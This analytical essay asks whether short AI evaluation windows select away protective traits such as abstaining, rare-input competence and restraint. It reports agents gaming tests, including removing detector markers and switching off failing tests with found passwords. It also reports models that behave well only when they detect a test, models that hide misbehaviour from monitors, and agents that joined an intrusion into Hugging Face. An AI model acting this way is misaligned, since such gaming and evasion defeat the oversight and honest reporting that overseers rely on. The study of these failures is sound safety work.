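In training, a program gives the model a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* (2026), an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, contrasts this with natural selection, in which an organism that dies childless passes nothing on. Even a useless intermediate state of a model provides information about which direction is better. Training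 also keeps only one set of parameters at a time, so an update doesn't eliminate a competing set.

An ability that helps with none of the current examples can still fade. Later updates change the parameters it relied on, and many training programs also pull all parameters slightly towards zero at every step. This is a little like mutations disabling unused genes.

Selection between versions starts with checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at different points in training. Developers score them on questions left out of training and usually continue with one. They can store the others and restore them intact, so a trait lost at this stage is easier to recover than one lost from a wild population.

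An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in software. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, an agent's descendants inherit its code, while the language model stays the same. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, uses a language model to write a changed version, and scores the new agent on coding tasks. New agents that still work join the archive even if they score below their parents. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but any archived agent can be picked, so a low score does not permanently remove a trait.

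Other agents change while they work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, which refines its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. It has no separate test period, so its evaluation window is the run so far.

A developer choosing what to release compares candidates on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and often in trials with a small share of users. One candidate usually wins, so this level is the closest to winner-take-all selection. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and the user trial, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The comparison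 had favoured a model whose fault became obvious only in wider use. OpenAI could reverse the mistake because it still had the earlier version, and it began to switch back within days.

Users move between products gradually, so competition for users shifts the shares of different models, as natural selection shifts the shares of variants in a population. If the developer of a popular model publishes its parameters, anyone can copy the model, train it further or merge it with another, and the copies keep many of its traits. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, its popularity affects later models indirectly, through income and records of what users liked.

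### Breeders and ecosystems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance of those differences. Hendrycks expected this selection to produce selfish systems that seek power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet these conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical Darwinian cases, small variations pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, copy improvements from rival lineages, replace whole designs at once, and choose changes because they partly understand what the changes will do.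 Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave, but only if advanced systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes breeder scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with self-copying programs are ecosystem scenarios, and even very simple programs in them evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

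The three also criticised the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders chose animals for traits that did not affect control, such as fur colour, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans stay in control because of their advantage in that ability. Selection also continues after release, when platforms may favour systems that hold users' attention and attackers may favour those with offensive skill. Trying to remove a self-copying system could make matters worse, as antibiotics can, because the copies that survive are those best at evading removal.

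In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry answers that selectors are still breeders even when there are many of them with different aims. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds also came from the separate decisions of thousands of people. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry offered as a step towards an ecosystem, scores its agents on benchmarks that humans chose. Boudry adds that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

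On this view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress uses the same criterion and counts house cats as only partly domesticated, because most roam. By that standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is fully domesticated. A model that anyone can download is closer to a house cat, although a person still decides to make each copy.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As systems grow more complex, they say, people can judge them only "phenotypically", by their behaviour, which limits how well people can test for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked the same way for millennia, choosing dogs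 without knowing any genetics.

Even many tests can miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The trials don't measure the rate of failures that occur only in conditions they left out.

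Most of the dispute concerns whether AI systems will acquire selfish traits. Which side is right matters less for insurance traits, because these can be lost even when humans control reproduction. Farmers chose which cereal plants to sow from, and cereals still lost much of the dormancy that protects grain in a wet harvest. But unlike an ecosystem, a breeder can deliberately keep a lower-yielding variety, as modern cereal breeders do when they want some dormancy.

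Rana and Singh propose measurable signs of evolution so that regulators need not settle the argument first. They would check whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist, how it produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent. These records would show when a lineage lost a trait, if someone had measured it in earlier versions.

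### Conditions for an insurance-like trait

A trait of an AI system resembles insurance if it passes from one version to the next, lowers scores on ordinary tests and raises success in rare cases. Ideally, researchers would measure both effects by comparing two versions that differ only in that trait. A trait that does not lower ordinary scores fails the definition, and so does one that helps in everyday use, because ordinary tests can detect its benefit.

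Some traits lower test scores but help users every day. These are easy to confuse with insurance, but they lower scores because the tests are poorly designed, and a longer series of the same tests would not reveal their value.

### Saying "I don't know"

When a language model is unsure, it can guess or admit that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Nearly all of the ten influential benchmarks they examined did this.

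Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts *w* points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *q* of being right can expect

*q* − *w*(1 − *q*)

points from answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*q* > *w*/(1 + *w*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (*w* = 0), any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers at random would score about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that admitted it didn't know would score zero. If *w* is 1/3, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, so a blind guess among four options breaks even. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in a test's instructions so that a model can adjust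 its caution.

OpenAI published an article with the paper that compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points. If each error loses *w* points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*w* and the more cautious model scores 22 − 26*w*. These scores are equal when *w* is 2/49, so a penalty of about 0.04 points per error is enough to erase o4-mini's lead. The models differ in more than caution, so the two-point gap is not a clean measure of how much abstaining lowers accuracy.

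Under the usual scoring of ordinary tests, a model that abstains gives up every point it might have won by a lucky guess. But the benefit of abstaining is often not rare. People who rely on a model for facts meet its errors every day, and a test that penalized wrong answers would show the benefit at once, so abstention in those uses does not meet the definition of an insurance trait.

Declining to answer when unsure meets the definition of insurance where wrong answers are nearly always harmless and occasionally disastrous. Suppose 999 in 1,000 wrong answers about drug doses do no harm because a pharmacist notices them, and the remaining one does 1,000 points of harm. The average penalty is then 1 point, so if a right answer earns 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. But a trial containing 200 wrong answers has about an 82% chance of including no disaster.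 Anyone who estimated the penalty from a trial without a disaster would put it at zero and prefer the model that always guesses.

### Competence on rare inputs

Large models are expensive to run, so developers compress them. They may prune a model, removing parameters that seem to contribute little, or quantise it, storing each parameter with fewer digits. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image-recognition models before and after compression. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the compressed models behaved quite differently on a small set of images, many of them unusual or of poor quality. Compression disproportionately harmed performance on kinds of image that were scarce in the data.

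A standard test can easily miss such a loss. Suppose one input in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and compression cuts accuracy on those inputs from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 questions that a model answers correctly 90% of the time, chance typically moves the score by about 0.3 points, more than seven times as much.

Whether this competence is an insurance trait depends on what the score includes. If developers compare models on accuracy alone, the extra parameters carry no penalty, and the larger model will usually score at least as well. If they also count speed or running costs, the trait becomes a disadvantage, because a compressed model that needs a quarter of the memory and loses no visible accuracy will look better in every ordinary comparison. Of the candidate traits, this one most clearly resembles insurance, because researchers have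 measured the loss on unusual inputs and developers compress models for the sake of the saving.

Compression can remove common skills as well as rare ones. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that pruning could badly damage language models on tasks that required knowledge, sometimes after removing only 25% to 30% of the parameters, while a common measure of text prediction barely changed. Because knowledge is useful every day, a developer needs only a better ordinary test to detect that loss.

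### Refusing requests and following rules

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. Results from 2025 are mixed on whether this training makes models worse at ordinary tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues found that safety training made reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, safer but worse at reasoning. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues used only 1,000 carefully chosen training examples. Safety improved by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, while reasoning performance fell by an average of 1.1% across five tasks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues reported in *SafeChain* that their training data improved safety and preserved performance on six reasoning benchmarks.

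The loss therefore seems to depend mostly on the training method, and a good method can make it very small. When the loss on those benchmarks is zero, refusal does not meet the definition. A loss near 1% could still determine which of two otherwise almost equal models a developer chooses, although the developer might not be able to tell it from noise.

Safeguards that block dangerous requests can also require more computation and lead a model to refuse ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The checks made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, they reduced the share of successful attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. A developer who left out the checks could serve almost a quarter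 more requests on the same machines. In 2026, Anthropic, which developed the checks, reported a version that used less computation and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so these drawbacks have been shrinking quickly.

The checks fit the definition fairly well, because they have a measured drawback in ordinary use and a benefit in the rare case of a serious attack. The developer passes them on from one release to the next, even though they are not part of the model's parameters. But while a seed that survives a drought benefits its own lineage, a model's refusal to help with a weapon mostly benefits possible victims. The developer's lineage gains only if the harm would have led to lost customers, lawsuits or regulation.

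Much ordinary rule-following is useful every day. Boudry describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for obedient and cooperative systems. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed developers towards better alignment, meaning closer agreement between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. An assistant that ignores instructions loses users within days, so even a short comparison favours one that obeys.

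The exception is a rule that interferes with the task. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and finds a password that would let it switch off the failing test. If the scorer checks only the final result, an agent that uses the password gets full marks, while one that leaves it alone may fail. Restraint then loses points whenever such a shortcut exists, and helps mainly on the rare occasions when the shortcut would do serious damage. This kind of restraint meets both conditions, but the safety training studies above did not measure it, since they tested refusals and reasoning.

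### Variety among answers and models

A model can give different answers to the same question because its output involves some chance. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common final result, which raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems by 17.9 percentage points. The method depends on variety, since a vote among identical answers would add nothing. Sampling more answers takes more computation, but the variety improves results on ordinary tests, so it doesn't meet the definition of insurance.

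Variety also worsens ordinary performance when a model gives only one answer, because some of its possible answers are worse than its best one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that training on human preferences made models better at handling unfamiliar inputs but substantially reduced the variety of their outputs. An insurance trait ought to help with unfamiliar inputs, so this result is evidence against treating variety of output as insurance in general.

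Variety among models might protect against failures that they would otherwise share. Suppose five models check designs for a dangerous fault, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in one of every 100,000 faulty designs. If they always make the same mistakes, all five miss it in one of every ten. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

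Choosing a less accurate model because it makes different mistakes lowers average accuracy but can help in a rare crisis, so it could meet the two conditions. However, the variety is a trait of the collection of models, just as a mixture of beaks is a trait of a finch population. It is a trait of one competitor only if a single developer or customer runs the whole collection and carries it forward. No study cited here measured both what such a collection loses on ordinary tasks and what it gains in a crisis.

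A single lineage of AI systems could also hedge if its copies behaved differently. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages that inherit probabilities of taking aligned or self-directed actions. Copies in one lineage act independently but face the same shocks, so the lineage can spread its risk, as in diversified bet hedging. The paper acknowledges that real copies may coordinate or face different risks, and that human organisations take part in the selection. Copies of one language model also share all their parameters and tend to respond alike to the same input. Their successes and failures are therefore probably much more closely correlated than the paper's model assumes, which would weaken the hedge.

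## Whether short evaluation windows would strip those traits

Cereals lost much of their dormancy because every harvest favoured the plants that sprouted on time. The worry that AI systems will lose insurance traits in a similar way rests on four premises:

1. Some traits of AI systems lower scores on ordinary tests and are useful only in rare crises.
2. The tests that developers use to compare systems rarely contain such a crisis.
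3. Selection keeps the systems with the best test scores.
4. Nothing else preserves the trait.

If all four premises are true, every round of testing is another chance to lose the trait. The first premise holds for at most a few traits, and competence on unusual inputs is the clearest example. Whether such a trait would disappear depends on the other three premises.

### How much a clean test proves

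If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because a system that fails at that rate still has about a 5% chance of passing every trial. To show at that confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one job in a million, a tester needs about three million jobs without a disaster.

The difficulty is greater when a developer compares two systems. Suppose a careful agent does not use any passwords it finds while repairing software, and completes 78% of its jobs. A reckless agent uses the passwords and completes 80%, but in one job out of 10,000 this destroys a customer's data. If the developer tests each agent on 3,000 jobs, the gap between their scores typically varies by about one point by chance, so the reckless agent scores higher about 97% of the time. Its test has only a 26% chance of including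 a job where it destroys data.

Even if the test includes a disaster, that single failure lowers the reckless agent's score by 0.03 points. The careful agent fails about 200 more ordinary jobs for every disaster it avoids, so it scores higher only if the scorer counts the lost data as worse than 200 ordinary failures. A larger test is more likely to include the disaster, but it doesn't change the ranking unless the score reflects the size of the harm.

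Testers can sometimes learn about failures they have not seen. The chance that a question draws a dangerous answer from a language model may be one in a thousand or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this chance for each test question and extrapolates to the much larger number of questions that users will ask. The researchers forecast how often a few later questions would exceed a risk threshold that every test question had stayed below, and their forecasts were accurate in all the settings they tried. Because the chances of complete dangerous answers were usually tiny, they worked with the chances of keywords that indicate such answers.

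The forecast depends heavily on what the tester assumes about the most extreme questions. When the researchers assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the chances follow a bell curve, moderate errors about those questions led to extreme underestimates of how often the behaviour would occur. For example, if the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, about one question in 32,000 exceeds it, but a tester who underestimates the standard deviation by 10% will expect about one in 230,000. A method that models the tail of the distribution did much better.

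This weakens the second premise for dangers that developers can name and that ordinary questions come close to triggering. It helps less with new kinds of questions. For example, testing a model on students' homework questions gives little evidence of what it would do for a chemist planning an attack.

Many researchers who build self-improving systems do not test them on new ordinary tasks either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help produce further ones. Only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to select the system, and 22% repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and checked the result of each run. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were 45% and 14%.

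Chen and colleagues did not count tests of rare dangers, but a study without new ordinary tasks is unlikely to include a new emergency. Repeated runs also matter, since a single run is only one history, like a field biologist's single record of an island. These are research papers, though, and companies may test a product more thoroughly before selling it.

### What selection does to a trait outside the score

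Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether selection can remove something useful that the score doesn't measure. The market had 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents tried to calculate the difference between two products of five-digit numbers, and each earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One version of the market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for every token, a short chunk of text, that an agent wrote.

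Each agent started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market they were in. In a control population, there were no payments and the program replaced two agents at random each round. Each version ran ten times.

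| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per agent, first round | Tokens per agent, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens because agents that write out their working use more tokens and are more often right. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and tokens written had a correlation of 0.82. Selection was also harsh. At the start, an average agent in that market lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

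Selection in this experiment removed accuracy, which brought no benefit in any round of the token market, so a longer window would not have preserved it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether selection removes traits that it rewards rarely. To test the insurance argument, an experimenter could charge for tokens in every round and fine wrong answers only occasionally. The charge would have to be lower than in this experiment, where an accurate agent that wrote 443 tokens a round would go bankrupt in its third round, probably before the first fine.

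Correlation with a trait that the score measures can also protect a trait that it leaves out. If the market had rewarded long answers, accuracy would probably have risen without being rewarded itself. To predict which traits will disappear, a developer therefore has to know which ones depend on the same behaviour as the score. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a connection that researchers already understood, and they note that others may be harder to anticipate.

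### When a longer window would help

Developers have known for years that a short window can favour the wrong choice. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied programs that use the results of short training runs to choose the learning rate, which sets how far a model's parameters move at each step. Even with runs of 100 steps, typical of such work at the time, the programs chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

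Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its loss is *x*²/2 + *y*²/200. Training starts at *x* = 0 and *y* = 10, so only changes in *y* can reduce the loss. The measured slope for *x* contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and with a high learning rate, that noise moves *x* away from 0 and raises the loss.

| Learning rate | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
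|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The low rate looks better in a short run because it keeps the noise small, but it barely changes *y*. A longer run reliably shows the benefit of the high rate. An insurance trait is harder to assess, because even a long run may not contain a crisis.

A similar problem affects agents that rewrite their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats an agent's coding score as evidence of its ability to improve itself, since an agent improves itself by changing code. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that this works only if agents that code better are also better at improving themselves. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues addressed the mismatch in 2025 with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

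Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks while its descendants average 42%, and another solves 45% while its descendants average 56%. A system that selects only on each agent's own score would build on the first. The Huxley–Gödel Machine would tend to build on the second, though it chooses partly at random so that clades with few results can still be chosen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the clade measure as an approximation to an ideal self-improving machine.

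Judging whole clades lengthens the evaluation window, but the descendants still take the same kind of tests. If those tests never require a protective ability, following more generations would not reveal it. The method could even speed up the loss of that ability if every descendant that kept it scored slightly lower.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a system can get worse at every step while its test score rises. For example, a program might solve all 20 tasks in a benchmark but exceed the time limit on each, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 20. If an update makes it solve one task within the limit but get another wrong, the timed score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 19, so a test that uses the timed score would accept the update. After ten such updates, both scores are 10.

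Each comparison in this example is accurate about what it measures, and the program is not deceptive, but the loss accumulates outside the time limit. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the limit for routine comparisons and occasionally repeating the test with a much longer one, which would reveal the missing answers. They built the example to prove that such a decline is possible, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

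### Faster search for the wrong target

AI developers can try many variants between one real crisis and the next, but Lo and Zhao show that this helps only if the test favours the right behaviour. In their model, an agent produces several variants of its behaviour in each generation, and an evaluator keeps the one closest to a target. In simulations of a population adapting to changed conditions, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth lost to unsuitable behaviour. With the right target, agents that also learned took about 6 generations if they tried one variant per generation and about 4 if they tried ten.

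An agent approaches the evaluator's target just as quickly when that target is wrong, and trying more variants still speeds up the approach. The measured results keep improving while the agent settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available. Lo and Zhao mention a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for false claims about having used tools by removing the markers the test used to detect them.

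Selection by real results can correct an evaluator's error, but only if a lineage with the right behaviour still exists, and small errors can take the longest to correct. Suppose a crisis comes in 5% of generations and the best lineage prepares 5% of its members, but the evaluator's target is 1%. If the best lineage starts as one individual in a million, it would need about 330 generations to catch up. If the target is 4%, it would need more than 11,000 generations, because the difference in growth is much smaller.

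In the model, the target stays fixed, but developers can replace a bad test, as they did after the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. They have to notice the problem first, though, and rising scores make that less likely.

### When selection removes agents that ignore rules

Real use could favour careful agents even if tests do not. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must sometimes choose between completing a task and keeping a rule of conduct that forbids it. In each generation, all the agent's copies face the same situation, and the environment rewards either completing the task or keeping the rule. Only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

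In a sandbox, an artificial setting where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, a lineage that always completes the task grows fastest. Among people who sometimes reward keeping the rule, the same lineage does well until the first generation in which they reward rule-keeping, and then it disappears. If people reward rule-keeping in one generation out of five, the lineage lasts five generations on average.

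The best long-run strategy is again probability matching, so 20% of the copies should keep the rule in this example. Each copy is then right 68% of the time, against 80% for a copy that always completes the task. If people reward the rule in only one generation out of 1,000, only one copy in 1,000 should keep it. This mixed lineage grows 0.1% more slowly than the task-only lineage in an ordinary generation, so after 1,000 generations without a crisis it would be 37% as large. If shares shift gradually, the mixed lineage is therefore likely to last until the rule is useful. A developer who keeps only the fastest-growing lineage would discard it at the first comparison.

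This result depends on all the copies sharing the same fate. If a different customer judged each copy separately, always completing the task would be best whenever customers rewarded it more than half the time. If the copies got one shared verdict in half of the generations and separate verdicts in the rest, the best proportion of copies completing the task in the 80% example would be 88%. Selection against reckless agents is strongest when a regulator or developer withdraws a whole version. A reckless lineage can do well if customers only drop the individual copies that fail them.

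The result also depends on what happens to copies that make the wrong choice. A customer might keep an assistant that was occasionally too cautious. If cautious copies still leave some successors, a lineage that always keeps the rule can do best, as long as rewards for breaking it are rare enough. The model does not predict how often regulators or customers would punish a violation, so it can't establish that selection in real use will preserve restraint.

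Brennan and colleagues relate the model to an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were scored on whether they captured a piece of text, called a flag, from a target program. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended route was closed. The model predicts that if developers copied only agents that captured flags, the agents would increasingly break rules to do so. The investigation did not establish how these agents acquired their behaviour, so the incident illustrates the problem but does not test the model.

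### How quickly task-only training erases a rule

An agent that has learned a rule from people may later train in a sandbox that rewards breaking it. In the model, the agent learns by counting. Suppose it has met a situation *h* times among people who always rewarded the rule, and then *n* times in a sandbox that always rewarded the task. If it had no strong expectation at the start, the share of its copies that break the rule is

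(1 + *n*)/(2 + *h* + *n*)

The share reaches half when *n* equals *h*, so reversing the rule takes as many contrary lessons as teaching it did. But some copies break the rule much earlier. If an evaluator checks one random copy at each exposure, the first violation typically appears after about √(2*h* ln 2) ≈ 1.18√*h* exposures. The table also includes an agent that forgets by moving its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment last rewarded.

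| Memory | Lessons from people | Sandbox exposures until half the copies break the rule | Exposures until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every lesson | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps every lesson | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps every lesson | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The first violation comes sooner when an agent is widely used. If an evaluator checks 100 copies of an agent with 1,000 lessons at each exposure, at least one copy will probably break the rule by the fourth exposure, compared with the 37th for a single copy. Most copies still keep the rule at that point, but that is little reassurance if one violation can do irreversible harm.

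Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks that took two numbers describing a situation and output the probability of completing the task. They trained the networks with human rewards for 20,000 generations, or about 139 exposures per situation, and then moved them to the sandbox. One network learned to predict which choice the environment would reward, using only the latest example at each step. After about 3.5 sandbox exposures per situation, it broke the rule more than 97% of the time. An otherwise identical network that also kept training on its whole history broke the rule only 12% of the time after 21 exposures, compared with about 13.6% from the counting formula.

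Replay, the practice of mixing old examples into later training, also preserves bad lessons. When the researchers put the sandbox first, for 2,000 generations, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards, while the network without replay fell below 10% within about 30 generations. These results are averages over five runs of very small networks. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on a language model but do not claim the same numbers would apply.

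The sandbox rewarded breaking the rule, whereas a test that merely left out the situation would not change the counts, so the counting agent would keep the rule indefinitely. A neural network could still lose it, since unused abilities can fade during training, but the clearest evidence of rapid loss comes from training that opposes the trait. Developers should therefore worry more if a trait lowers scores than if the tests never use it.

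### Crises that developers can foresee

The strongest reason to doubt the fourth premise is that developers can choose to keep a protective trait because they understand what it is for, even if it has never improved a score. A developer can write a rule against helping with a weapon before anyone has asked for such help, whereas natural selection can't prepare a lineage for an event that none of its ancestors met.

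In the model of Brennan and colleagues, a developer can give an agent a strong initial expectation that people will reward following the rule, or can make the forbidden action impossible. If the initial expectation counts as 10,000 lessons and the agent then learns 100 more from people, reversing the rule takes about 10,100 sandbox exposures. A first violation becomes likely after about 119 exposures instead of 12. If the action is impossible, no amount of sandbox training changes that.

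Strong protection is dangerous when the developer is wrong. Suppose people reward the forbidden action in 5% of exposures. A lineage that never takes it leaves no successors the first time this happens, so it survives for 20 exposures on average. The researchers also calculated the chance that a population of 100 copies would survive 139 exposures, with the number of copies restored after each one. It was 92% for an agent with no strong initial expectation and about 0.1% for an agent whose expectation counted as 10,000 lessons. These losses are so severe because the model removes every copy that makes the unrewarded choice, whereas a real customer would often forgive a refusal.

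Foresight also works only for dangers that someone can describe. A rule against sharing passwords won't help an agent that faces a new kind of fraud in which nobody mentions a password. Developers can respond by giving agents general habits, such as stopping to ask a person when a situation is unfamiliar. Brennan and colleagues leave that option out of their model and acknowledge that it could change their comparison between learned and built-in rules. Stopping to ask would interrupt many harmless jobs, so it would itself be an insurance trait, and short tests of completed work would count against it.

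### Staged crises

A developer can stage crises in a test, making a rare danger common enough for selection to act on how agents respond. In the earlier example, the reckless agent completed 80% of ordinary jobs and the careful one 78%. Suppose the careful agent also passes every staged crisis and the reckless one fails them all. The two agents score equally if crises make up about 2% of the test, but at 5% the careful agent scores 79.1% and the reckless one 76%. A test of 3,000 jobs would then contain 150 crises, enough to measure the difference well, although the same danger arises in only one real job out of 10,000.

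This is a powerful remedy, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a disaster or estimate how often one occurs in real use. In effect, the developer selects for behaviour in a crisis separately from success in ordinary conditions. Plants on Tumamoc Hill have no equivalent, because their seeds don't go through simulated droughts before real ones.

But staging works only if agents behave in the test as they would in a real crisis. Suppose a third agent can tell a staged job from a real one and is careful only in staged jobs. It would complete 80% of ordinary jobs and pass every staged crisis, for a total of 81%. It would score higher than the careful agent but be as dangerous as the reckless one. Selection would favour such an agent even if it had no intent to deceive and its care merely happened to coincide with signs of a test.

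Brennan and colleagues cite a related 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. With strong enough training, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. A penalty in a staged crisis may similarly teach a model to avoid showing the signs that a tester looks for.

The experiment with small networks gives a weaker reason for concern. The researchers gave one network an extra input that marked the situations in which people never rewarded breaking the rule. They then raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training. The network with the marker broke the rule 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same network without it. The experiment shows that a clear signal of danger during training can make a rule less dependable in new conditions, but it is not direct evidence about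 staged crises because the marker did not identify tests.

Moser and colleagues prove that the problem cannot disappear entirely. For any automatic test that always either approves or rejects a program, someone could write a program that runs the test on its own code, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected. The test's verdict would be wrong either way. Randomising or hiding the test makes such a program harder to write but not logically impossible.

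This proof concerns tests that must be right about every possible program. A test that allows each program limited time can block this trick, because the program may not have time to run the whole test inside itself. A developer can also accept a test that rejects many good systems to let fewer bad ones through. The proof does not address how easily a system can distinguish a test from real use, which is the practical question for most systems.

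### Vetoes before release

A developer can test safety separately from performance and exclude a system that fails, even if it performs best on everything else. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the language model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision did not follow performance scores, so it is a clear exception to the third premise and an example of something other than those scores protecting a trait.

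A veto works only if a test reveals the danger. OpenAI's tests apparently produced the unwanted behaviour often enough for the company to notice it. A failure that occurs once in a million jobs would probably not have stopped the release. A veto also comes after training, which may already have removed the trait. The developer would then have to restore it or start again from an earlier version.

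Repeated submissions can weaken a veto further. Suppose a safety test catches 90% of unsafe candidates, and a developer submits ten that all lack the same protective trait. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is about 65%. A developer who releases one that passed is releasing an unsafe system because of a testing error. If the mistakes are strongly correlated, the ten candidates will usually all fail or all pass, and repeated submission matters less.

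Statistical controls can reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues describe work by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by existing evaluation methods were not real improvements. A procedure with a guaranteed error limit reduced this share to zero in their live experiments. Such a procedure limits mistakes only about the quality that the test measures, so it does not protect against a danger that the test leaves out.

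### Archives and losses that nobody can undo

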